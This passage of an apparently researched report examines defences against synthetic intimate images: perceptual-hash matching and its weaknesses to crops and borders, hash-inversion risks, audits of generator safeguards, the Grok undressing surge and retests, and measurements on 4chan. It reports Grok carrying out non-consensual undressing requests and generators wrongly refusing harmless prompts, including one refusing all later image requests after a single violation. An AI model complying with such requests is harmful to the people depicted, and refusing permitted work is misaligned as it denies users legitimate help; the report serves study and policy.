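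The reason is that photographs resemble one another in ways that affect many bits at once. Passport photos all show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so their slow wave patterns are alike. Dalins and colleagues found that some of PDQ's bits were biased towards 0 or 1 within a single type of picture, particularly abuse images, and that the bias shrank when they mixed several types. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, adding the same black border to unrelated photos brought their codes slightly closer together.

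Small differences in the false-match rate matter because listed images are rare among uploads. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 100 million uploads, 100 of which are copies of listed images, and its system correctly flags 90 of those copies, a recall of 90 per cent. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 10 million of the other uploads, it makes about 10 false matches, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 per cent. At 1 in a million, it makes about 100 false matches, and precision falls to 47 per cent. Staff can check flagged pictures before removing them, and guidance from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, addresses such checks. At the higher rate, however, more than half of the pictures they checked would be false alarms.

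These rates are per upload, and a platform compares each upload with every hash on its list. If the list has N hashes and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, the expected number of false matches per upload is N × p. With a million hashes, the better rate in the example requires a p of 1 in 10 trillion.

Laboratory tests cannot measure false match rates this low. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports one of the largest recent comparisons, with 98,985 product photographs as the list. For the main results, each method's match threshold was set to allow about one false match in 10 million comparisons. At that setting, PDQ wrongly matched 1 per cent of the unlisted pictures tested. The same rate on 100 million uploads would produce a million wrong flags.

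Matching against a list of intimate images would probably do better than that. Product catalogues contain many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, and these caused many of the false matches. The person shown in a listed intimate image will usually want near-copies removed too. But the coin-toss figure doesn't measure the false-match rate for such a list, and no published test does.

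### What everyday changes do to the codes

McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 of the Flickr photographs and compared each altered copy with its original, using several hashes including PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. The table shows the average share of hash bits that changed. PDQ's limit of 31 bits is 12 per cent of its hash.

| Change to the picture | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 1% | 1% |
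| Enlargement by half | 2% | under 1% |
| Small thumbnail | 7% | 8% |
| Small watermark | 10% | 6% |
| 5% cropped from each edge | 33% | 6% |
| Black border | 39% | 8% |
| Mirror image | 50% | 28% |

PDQ works well when a change leaves everything in the image in place, but poorly when it moves things. A light crop or a border shifts the image relative to all of PDQ's wave patterns, which have fixed positions in the frame. Compression mostly affects the high-frequency patterns, which PDQ discards.

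Dalins and colleagues got similar results with 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations, the test material closest to what a hash list contains. After a change of file format, 99.96 per cent of the images still matched. Nearly all thumbnails 256 pixels long also matched, as did most at 64 pixels, but the codes became unreliable at 32 pixels. Added text rarely caused a miss. PDQ missed just over half the images when a solid police logo, a quarter the size of the picture's shorter side, was placed in the corner. Even light cropping usually prevented a match.

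They suggest treating cropping and rotation as deliberate attempts to avoid detection. That seems too narrow for intimate images. The pupils in Hingham took screenshots of a Snapchat picture to show it around, and a screenshot can easily add a border or cut off an edge. StopNCII, a service through which adults submit hashes of their own intimate images, warns in its *FAQ* that the original hash may not match a cropped or filtered copy. It advises people who have only a screenshot to remove any border before hashing it.

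Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. PDQ can compute eight codes for a picture, one for each way of mirroring it or turning it by a right angle. In the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, comparing all eight raised PDQ's recall from 49.5 to 54.6 per cent with no loss of precision. Another hash, the ISCC Image-Code, trims plain borders first, and it matched every picture to which the researchers had added a wide margin. A platform could also trim borders before computing PDQ, and it can add the hash of each altered copy it finds to its list.

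Much less evidence is available on PhotoDNA. Microsoft controls access to it, so neither McKeown and Buchanan nor Kazempourradi and colleagues included it. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that PhotoDNA shares PDQ's weakness with crops and borders.

### Learned hashes

NeuralHash is one of a newer group of hashes that use a neural network instead of fixed wave patterns. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) presents another, DinoHash. A network called DINOv2, trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its altered copies, turns the picture into 768 numbers. A further calculation condenses these into 96 numbers that are as unrelated to each other as possible. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0. The condensing step is meant to bring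 the bits closer to the independent coin tosses that the false-match formula assumes.

Learned methods handle movement much better, because the network's output depends more on what the picture shows than on where it lies in the frame. Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to the middle 70 per cent of each side and checked whether the closest entry on the list was the true original. It was in none of the cases for PDQ, 91 per cent for the smaller of two versions of DINOv2, and 98 per cent for SSCD, a network trained specifically to recognise altered copies.

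With false matches limited to one in 10 million comparisons, PDQ's recall across all 35 kinds of change was 49.5 per cent. The larger DINOv2 reached 65.0 per cent, SSCD 71.2 and the best method 75.5. These averages depend heavily on the mix of changes, which included large rotations and crops that removed most of the picture, so they are not estimates of recall on a real platform. The ranking is more informative, as is the finding that every method performed poorly when the picture was only part of a larger one. When the researchers placed pictures inside a screenshot template, the best method found 18 per cent of the originals, and PDQ and the other traditional hashes found none.

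A learned hash isn't always better. Singhi and colleagues reported that DinoHash outperformed earlier hashes, but in the later test its recall was only 23.7 per cent, less than half of PDQ's. The network did recognise the pictures, since the true original was the closest entry in 77 per cent of cases with DinoHash, against 58 per cent with PDQ. But 96 bits are probably too few to separate altered copies from unrelated pictures when the limit on false matches is strict. The two best methods in the test store thousands of bits per picture, and their makers trained them on data licensed only for non-commercial use, which is an obstacle for companies.

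### Video

vPDQ treats a video roughly as a series of pictures. It computes a PDQ code at regular intervals, for example once a second, and calculates the share of frames that match. TMK+PDQF, which Facebook released together with PDQ, also takes the order of events into account. It converts the video to 15 frames a second, describes each frame with a variant of PDQ and averages these descriptions over several time periods. It first runs a quick comparison of the overall averages, then a detailed comparison of only the videos that pass.

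Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 abuse videos. It recognised every copy with a lower bitrate, a smaller frame or a different file format. It missed many copies with watermarks, crops or an added five-second opening title screen. Watermarks and crops had also caused many misses with photographs. Removing the first five seconds had little effect on videos of five minutes or more but lowered the scores of short ones. This is a concern for synthetic videos because most of those Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan lasted only five to eight seconds.

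Kazempourradi and colleagues altered five-second clips in 24 ways. TMK+PDQF matched 63 per cent of the altered copies and vPDQ matched 58 per cent. The researchers had set the thresholds to allow false matches for 1 per cent of unlisted clips, but on new clips the rates were 6.6 per cent for TMK+PDQF and 3.2 per cent for vPDQ. These figures are rough, because the researchers had only 20 source clips for setting the thresholds, many of them from the same few films, but the results suggest that short videos are harder to match reliably than photographs.

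StopNCII uses neither system. According to its *FAQ*, it uses PDQ or PhotoDNA for photos and MD5 for videos. Sites usually recompress the videos they host, which changes the MD5 hash, so a clip downloaded from one site and posted on another normally won't match the list. StopNCII recommends hashing a few screenshots of the video as well, which can at least catch its preview image.

### A second picture from the same photograph

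All these tests measure whether software can recognise altered copies of a finished picture. Synthetic images raise a further problem, because Ben can run the tool on Anna's birthday photograph again and get a new picture with a new hash. Someone has to find and list each new picture separately, so 20 runs would require 20 entries. A real intimate photograph can also have many altered copies, but nobody can produce new originals of it at will.

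The distance between the two hashes depends on how much the pictures have in common. Two experiments by Kazempourradi and colleagues come close to the extremes, though neither used synthetic intimate images. In the first, they tested different photographs of products whose pictures were already on the list. The hashes almost never matched, and even the most permissive learned method found a match only 0.7 per cent of the time. A picture that shows Anna in a new pose and setting would probably go unmatched too.

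In the other experiment, the researchers edited part of each listed picture and checked whether it still matched. The edits resemble those of a tool that replaces only the body and keeps the face and background. With SSCD, 99 per cent of pictures matched when the edit covered 1 per cent of the area, but only 33 per cent did when it covered a quarter. Replacing a body can change more than a quarter of a picture, so some second versions might match, but most probably would not.

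Raising the match limit would catch more synthetic versions, but it could also lead a platform to block Anna's harmless birthday photograph. The original has the same face and background as both synthetic versions, so a limit loose enough to link those two to each other could also link them to the original.

### Classifiers for unlisted images

Hash matching cannot detect a picture that is not on any list, but a classifier can, because it analyzes the picture's content. Platforms can use nudity classifiers and also detectors of AI images, which look for traces that generators leave. Singhi and colleagues use a system that first searches a register of hashes and passes the picture to such a detector only if it finds no match.

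Singhi and colleagues describe well-known weaknesses of such detectors. A detector trained on images from one generator often does poorly on images from another, and resizing or compression can destroy the traces it relies on. The researchers report that their own detector improves accuracy by 25 per cent on popular generators, but new generators keep appearing.

Even two perfect classifiers could not detect consent. A platform that bans all nudity can remove every sexual picture under its own rules, but a platform that allows nudity still has to find out whether a picture shows a real person and whether that person consented.

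Classifiers also make far more mistakes than hashes. If one wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 uploads, the invented platform with 100 million uploads would have 100,000 false alarms. A classifier is better used to choose pictures for people to review. Facebook's announcement describes a similar sequence for terrorist propaganda, in which the company identifies a piece of content, removes it and then hashes it. This sequence could put the hash of Anna's picture on a list before she has heard of the post, provided a reviewer could tell that the picture was abusive.

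### What a hash reveals about the picture

Victims can submit a hash without sending the picture to anyone, which is a large part of the appeal. Take It Down (the service for people who were under 18 in the picture, not the US law of the same name) computes a PDQ hash on the user's own device. It told users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) showed that this claim was too strong. They trained a generative model to guess pictures of faces from their hashes alone, using PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and one simpler hash. The guesses often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape.

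It is less clear how much a stolen hash would reveal in practice. When Hawkes and colleagues used PDQ to hash the faces guessed from PDQ codes, the results matched the original codes on 55 per cent of their bits on average, compared with about 50 per cent for unrelated pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues used reconstructions from PDQ codes to search for the original among 5,000 product photos, and found it 0.2 per cent of the time, ten times the rate expected by chance. Reconstructions from the longer codes of learned methods found it up to 1.9 per cent of the time. None of these experiments used intimate images, and a better-equipped attacker could probably recover more. Hawkes and colleagues argue that services should protect hashes almost as carefully as the pictures themselves.

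As a remedy, Hawkes and colleagues propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties find out which items they have in common and learn nothing about the rest. A platform would learn that it hosts a reported picture, but it would not see the hashes of pictures it doesn't host. Apple planned to use this method in the CSAM scanning system for which it built NeuralHash, but abandoned the system over privacy objections. The main difficulty is scale, because large platforms store billions of images and the calculations take a lot of computing power. Hawkes and colleagues knew of no existing protocol suited to matching a few reported hashes against a very large platform's images with a charity as intermediary.

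Approximate matching adds a complication because the two hashes may differ by a few bits. Singhi and colleagues encrypt the hashes in a way that still lets a computer calculate the distance between them. Several organisations hold parts of the key and must cooperate to decrypt the result. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation, in which a secret key determines how the numbers from DINOv2 become bits. A model trained with the wrong key identified pictures no better than chance, but the method reduced recall from 61 to 52 per cent.

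Until services adopt such protections, Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit a hash only if the picture is already online or they have serious reason to expect it will be soon. Anna's picture is already on a public forum, so they would advise her to submit its hash. The choice is harder for someone who has only received a threat.

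## Audits of hosted generators: refusals, filters and the Grok episode

Unlike a platform that matches hashes, the owner of a hosted generator can prevent a synthetic intimate image of Anna from being made. How well this protects her depends on which checks the owner has built and how strict they are.

### The checks between Ben and a finished picture

Every large service has usage rules. The rules don't stop anyone by themselves, but they give the company a standard for its filters and grounds for closing accounts. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba all prohibit sexual content, according to the comparison in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). xAI, the company behind Grok, has made its rules more specific over time. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) emphasised users' control over the service and warned that they could lose their accounts for violations.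 By July 2026 its policy expressly banned "undressing or nudifying real persons", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026).

The company can also check Ben's instruction. Older filters searched for forbidden words. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model now compares the whole request with company policy before the image generator receives it. But checking the words alone does little when they are harmless and the problem is the photograph.

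Software can also examine the uploaded photograph and estimate whether it shows a real person or a drawing, whether the person looks like a child, and whether the picture is already sexual. Like the software on platforms, it cannot tell whether Anna agreed. A company can avoid that question by rejecting photographs of people. OpenAI did this in part when it launched its video generator Sora 2, restricting uploads that showed a photorealistic person. In an image editor, the same rule would block everyone who wants to retouch a family portrait. OpenAI says its image service analyses the photograph and the instruction together, which can reveal a harmful edit when neither looks suspicious alone.

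The model itself may refuse. Developers train it to do so by pairing requests with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjusting the model's parameters until it tends to answer in the same way. They can then have people or another model grade its answers to new requests, and train it towards the answers that scored well. In many services, the chat model handles refusals and the image generator behind it only produces the images. A chat model can take the whole conversation into account, including a remark that the woman in the photo doesn't know about the request. But training only makes the intended answers more likely, so the model may refuse a request in one conversation and carry it out in the next. It may also refuse a harmless request because it contains a word that often appeared in the harmful examples.

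A check on the finished picture, before Ben receives it, works however he worded his request. OpenAI uses one monitoring model for both the inputs and the output. Nudity is fairly easy to detect in the finished picture. A picture of a woman in a bikini is harder to judge, because it could be a swimwear advertisement or an altered photograph of Anna.

Finally, the company can review an account's requests over time and close the account. This helps against people who keep trying, but the company may already have delivered a harmful picture by then.

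Several imperfect checks can be strong in combination. If three checks each miss one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a request that gets past one language model may well get past another.

OpenAI tested its whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. In the sexual category, the safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent of the prompts, 10.4 per cent led to an acceptable picture, and 0.52 per cent produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The previous version, Images 2.0, let through 2.07 per cent. These failure rates match one failure in 193 prompts for the new version and four for the old, and OpenAI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant. Compromising pictures of real people fall under a separate category that also includes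 religious satire, where the failure rate was 1.64 per cent.

The rates apply to deliberately difficult prompts, so they can't be multiplied by OpenAI's total output. The company puts that output at more than 3 billion images a week, according to The Next Web. If users hypothetically made one such attempt for every million images, about 16 of the 3,000 weekly attempts would succeed. Testing a fixed list of prompts also doesn't measure how well the system would block someone who learns from each refusal. Security researchers found a method that got nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models fairly consistently, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

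### Grok on X

xAI owns the social network X as well as Grok, so a single company controlled both the generator and the platform. People could use Grok on its own website and app, or through its account on X. On X, a user could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok to alter the photograph in it, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. Musk marketed Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2025 xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" that generated adult content on Grok's website.

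*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people grew during December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days, according to a count by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) for the New York Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

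AI Forensics found that users did not need any tricks because Grok carried out plain requests. Many of those users would probably never have looked for a nudification service or installed an open-weight model. If so, easy access and publicity created much of the demand, which supports Kamachee and colleagues' argument that imperfect safeguards can still deter casual users. The jump may not be due to publicity alone, though, because Grok's behaviour may have changed at about the same time. Fortune reported that Grok apparently began granting many more such requests in late December.

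*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, was the first systematic look at the pictures. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and in nearly all of these the person who called on Grok had not written the original post. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users in the same week, without selecting for content. A Google vision model classified 53 per cent of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Public figures appeared in 6 per cent of all the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

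Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points around the 53 per cent figure, so the true share is probably between 43 and 63 per cent.

### Why the counts differ

Two other counts covered the height of the surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised and projected a total of about 3 million such images. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised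 images of women.

The gap of more than a million comes largely from what each group counted. The newspaper counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative. CCDH also counted men and children, and included anyone in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. Its count also covered two more days. Bouchaud looked only at clothing and stopped on 1 January, just after the surge began. Another researcher, Genevieve Oh, arrived at 85 per cent, according to TechSpot.

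Chance explains very little of the difference. With 20,000 random images, CCDH's 65 per cent has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Its estimate for children is less certain, because it projects 101 sampled images to a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes in judging age.

None of these figures is a count of synthetic intimate images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of people Grok had invented. It did not assess consent either, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. Bouchaud found that people mostly called on Grok under other people's posts, which suggests that consent was often missing, but that finding also covers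 people who were only asking Grok a question.

People disagree about whether bikini pictures should be included in the count. Many laws cover only nudity or sexual acts. AI Forensics argues that this is too narrow, because a picture that puts a woman in a bikini or removes her hijab can also humiliate her. Some of the women shown clearly felt violated. One demanded on 5 January that a picture of her be deleted at once, saying she had never given permission.

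Even by the lowest estimate, the scale was unusual. Conger and colleagues compare it with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose, since those videos were explicit and many of Grok's pictures were not, but the forum had taken years to build its collection.

### Two restrictions in six days

On 9 January (still 8 January in the United States), when regulators in several countries were already making inquiries, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78 per cent. Conger and colleagues report a significant fall but give no figure. The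 restriction did not ban any type of image, and AI Forensics objected that X had started charging for the capability instead of removing it.

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X would also block all Grok and X users from creating such pictures in places where they are illegal. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily said it was not immediately clear which places those were.

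AI Forensics sampled Grok's images on X again on 13 and 14 January. The share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. X announced the new rule only as this sample ended, so either the company had tightened its filters before the announcement or something else had brought the share down.

A simple formula shows what the measurement leaves open. Let h be the number of requests for pictures of people in minimal attire, c the share of those requests that Grok carries out, and o the number of other pictures it makes. Then

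share of pictures in minimal attire = h × c / (h × c + o)

Suppose that at first Grok received 53 such requests for every 47 other pictures it made, and carried them all out, so that such pictures made up 53 per cent of the total. For the share to fall to 10 per cent with the same 47 other pictures, Grok would have to make only about 5 of them. This could happen if Grok started refusing nine in ten of these requests, or if users made only five and Grok still carried them all out. The published pictures would look the same in both cases.

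There were good reasons for h to change. Three quarters of the earlier output had come from people who now had to pay, and subscribers may ask for different things and can be easier to identify. News coverage had reported that governments were investigating, and X had threatened permanent suspensions. Publicity also worked in the opposite direction, since Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features on 7 and 8 January, according to Indicator.

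Other evidence bears directly on c. Conger and colleagues found that after the 14 January announcement, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's website and app offer a rough comparison, because their users had read the same news but xAI had not applied the same restriction there. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, far more explicit than anything common on X. If embarrassment or boredom had ended the surge, one would expect some sign of either on the website and app too.

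Technical restrictions therefore probably caused much of the fall on X, although nobody can say how much each one contributed. Their effect on abuse as a whole is much less certain. Pictures made on the website and app are not public by default, so outsiders have no count from before or after the change. Some people who lost the feature on X may have moved to the app, where the company could still have refused their requests.

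### Retests of Grok

Tests in which the tester chooses the requests sent to Grok avoid the problem of a changing user base. On 14 to 16 January and again on 27 and 28 January, nine Reuters reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results, which were published in February.

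Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82 per cent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in the second. With so few attempts, a gap of this size would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything.

The reporters told Grok that the people shown had not agreed, which is information a safeguard normally lacks. In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round they had also described the person as particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had explained that the pictures were meant to degrade. The text alone was enough to justify a refusal. Of the 24 requests that failed across both rounds, only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. The rest included silence, generic error messages and pictures of a different, apparently invented person, so some of these failures may not have been refusals.

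The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. The test therefore shows that Grok complied with requests despite being told that the subjects did not consent, but it does not measure how often Grok would produce the most serious kind of image.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another gap, reported by the technology site The Verge. A Verge reporter uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed his clothing through the app, the website and the chat window on X. The website did not require an account, so xAI could not rely on closing accounts to stop misuse there.

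In the spring, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised images of real women that users had posted to X within a month. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a review of hundreds of public links to Grok creations. Dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, some made without the subject's consent. The links were undated, so some of the pictures may have been older than the restrictions. Such reviews show that failures continued after xAI's promises, but not how often Grok failed, because nobody knows how many requests it refused. In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

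### The same requests to other services

Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. Grok's behaviour evidently resulted from its owner's choice, not from a technical limit of hosted generators.

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, though it was not specifically about undressing. They took 660 pictures in 11 risk categories, half harmless and half not, and paired each with nine general instructions. Three instructions asked for neutral edits, such as improving the brightness, three asked the system to blur or soften sensitive content, and three asked it to add or emphasise harmful content. They sent all 5,940 combinations to Gemini, to an OpenAI image model and to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. These were 2025 models, which the companies have since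 replaced or improved.

Gemini blocked 87 per cent of the harmful instructions and the OpenAI model 82 per cent. When the picture was harmful and the instruction neutral, they blocked only 24 and 22 per cent, so refusals depended much more on the text than on the picture. OpenAI's model refused one harmful instruction every time but carried out another a third of the time. A separate moderation tool had given the two instructions the same risk score, so particular words may have triggered the refusals.

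Sexual pictures were the main exception. Gemini allowed 65 per cent of edits to harmless pictures in the sexual category but only 24 per cent of edits to pictures that were actually sexual. OpenAI's model allowed 60 and 15 per cent respectively. Nudity-detection software has had years to mature, and the companies clearly use it, but it would not flag Ben's upload, because Anna is fully dressed in it.

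A second test by Yang and colleagues comes closer to his request. They applied harmful instructions to 200 everyday photographs unrelated to any risk category. Gemini blocked 89 per cent of the instructions, and the OpenAI model blocked 69 per cent. They recorded only whether the system returned an edited image, not whether that image was harmful, so an instruction that got through did not necessarily produce a harmful picture.

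Yang and colleagues ran the open-weight version of Qwen on their own machine, and it carried out all 5,940 requests. Alibaba's hosted service, built on the same model, blocked 62 per cent of edits to sexual pictures, but only 7 per cent of the harmful instructions overall. Hosting therefore added a working nudity filter but very little other protection.

### Harmless requests that services refuse

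Some harmless requests resemble ones that a service should refuse. A nurse may want a drawing for a leaflet on breast examination, an art teacher a Renaissance-style nude, and a shop a model in this summer's swimwear. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often services get such cases wrong. They had a language model write thousands of harmless prompts that sound risky, and a matching set of harmful ones. The table gives the share of prompts that each generator refused in the sexual category, which treats sex education and wellness as legitimate.

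| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a filter | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all categories, generators that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But in the table, DALL-E 3 stopped practically as many harmful sexual prompts as Imagen 3 with about half the wrongful refusals. Cheng and colleagues attribute DALL-E 3's good balance to using both a language model that judges the request and a filter on the picture.

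These rates overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had often refused, to concentrate on borderline cases. All five systems are also now old. When the researchers had a language model reword the harmless sexual prompts, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 68 to 50.5 per cent, but only two thirds of the new prompts kept their meaning, so the nurse might get a picture that doesn't suit her leaflet.

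A refusal can also affect later requests. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 chats in which an image request first broke the rules on copyright. The researchers then asked for four unrelated, harmless pictures in each chat. The chatbot refused 116 of these 120 requests, but none of 40 made in chats without the earlier violation. It refused to make a picture of a coffee cup all 30 times, yet still answered requests for computer code. Blocking later image requests in this way might slow down a user who keeps rewording a request for a nude, but the pictures blocked in this experiment were all harmless.

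Some wrongful refusals block edits that would make a picture less harmful. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini and the OpenAI model to blur or soften sensitive parts of a harmful picture, each model declined about a fifth of the time. Someone preparing a screenshot as evidence might make the same request.

On everyday photographs, Gemini blocked 3.6 per cent of harmless edits and the OpenAI model 0.7 per cent. When harmful requests are rare, even these low rates mean that most blocked requests would be harmless. If 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, a service with Gemini's rates would rightly block 888 and wrongly block about 36,000, so about one blocked request in 40 would be harmful. At the OpenAI model's rates, about one in 11 would be harmful, but 315 harmful requests would get through instead of 112. Most people wrongly refused lose a minute and try again, which a company can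 reasonably accept, but closing accounts after a single block would be unreasonable because most of them would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

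## Measurements of open models and the communities that use them

Nobody can count the requests people make to open-weight models on their own machines, so researchers have studied the forums where users post finished images, the repositories where they share fine-tuned variants, and the websites of nudification services.

### A request board on 4chan

Cui and colleagues made the most detailed count of finished images. On 27 January 2026, they began following a 4chan board where people post a photograph, usually an ordinary one of a clothed person, and ask others to turn it into a sexual image. In 41 days they collected 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files. They then had to separate the synthetic intimate images from source photographs, memes and real pornography.

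The researchers first used a nudity detector to discard pictures that weren't sexual. A commercial detector of AI images then classified 13,539 of the remaining pictures as generated from scratch. Such detectors often miss undressing edits, in which a tool replaces only the clothed parts of the body, because most of the picture is still a real photograph. The researchers trained their own detector for these edits, and it found another 2,363. They counted all 8,203 videos as synthetic after checking 200 by hand and finding that more than 98 per cent were. The total came to 24,105 items, about a third of them videos.

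The detector for undressing edits is the least certain part of this count. The researchers built it from 206 pictures, half of them real photographs, and held back 42 to test it. It classified all 42 correctly, but only about 21 of those would have been edits. A detector that misses one edit in ten would still catch all 21 about 11 per cent of the time. The software also didn't check whether the person in a picture exists, so the total may include some invented people, though probably few, because people on the board ask for images of someone in particular.

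### Who the images show

Of the 24,105 items, 55.8 per cent showed people who were not celebrities. The share was higher for videos (60.3 per cent) than for pictures (53.5 per cent). The definition of a celebrity included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one social network.

A Google AI model classified people as celebrities or non-celebrities, with a second pass to check the first, and was right for 88 of 100 test images. If it was wrong 12 per cent of the time overall, always in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as 44 per cent or as high as 68 per cent. But 12,615 of the 16,876 requests (75 per cent) were for non-celebrities, which also suggests that most targets are private people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from an earlier period on the same board and found that 86 per cent asked for synthetic intimate images.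 Most seemed to concern private people, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Cui and colleagues call this a shift because non-celebrities made up only 4.7 per cent of targets in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. MrDeepFakes, the large site that closed in May 2025, allowed only celebrities as targets, so a study of that site could hardly have found someone like Anna. The figures therefore don't measure how quickly abuse of private people has grown, although cheaper and simpler tools have surely contributed to that growth.

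### Which models made the images

The commercial detector also ranks the generators that may have made a picture, and Cui and colleagues accepted the top-ranked one. For each video, they tested five frames and took a majority vote. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4 per cent of the fully generated pictures and Flux, a newer model from Black Forest Labs, for 15.3 per cent. Wan accounted for 66.5 per cent of the videos and Hunyuan for 7.3 per cent. All four are available with open weights.

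These percentages are less exact than they look. The study gives no error rate for identifying the generator, and it accepts the top-ranked generator even when two candidates are almost tied. Fine-tuning, like compression, may also alter the traces the detector relies on.

This analysis excludes undressing edits, which make up 15 per cent of the synthetic pictures, because the detector can't attribute them reliably. Stable Diffusion's share of all the synthetic pictures would be 36 per cent if it made none of these edits and 51 per cent if it made all of them. It would be the leading family at either figure. The omission still matters, since undressing is the main product of nudification services and the excluded pictures may therefore be the ones most likely to have come from them.

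The name of a model also doesn't show where it ran. A nudification service can run Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and its pictures would carry the same traces as those made on a private computer. The results are therefore good evidence that open-weight models are the main technology behind the images on this board, but weaker evidence that most of the people who made them had installed a model at home.

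The choice of forum matters too, because 4chan attracts people who run and adapt models themselves. Ben, who used a quick tool and sent the result to six friends, would not appear in the data. Even on 4chan, open models are not the only ones in use. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. The hosted chatbot Grok received 12.9 per cent of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion with 11.7 per cent. Mentions don't show how many images were made with each model, and some posters may only have been complaining about refusals, but skilled users were evidently interested in a hosted generator when they thought it might comply.

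In the 4chan study, SDXL, a larger member of the Stable Diffusion family, made 36.4 per cent of the celebrity pictures but only 18.2 per cent of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the many SDXL variants that reproduce a particular celebrity. Most private people have no such variant, but current tools can depict them without one. The gap was smaller for videos, which usually start from one photograph whoever the target is. Wan made 61.0 per cent of the celebrity videos and 70.7 per cent of the rest.

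### Many requests and few named producers

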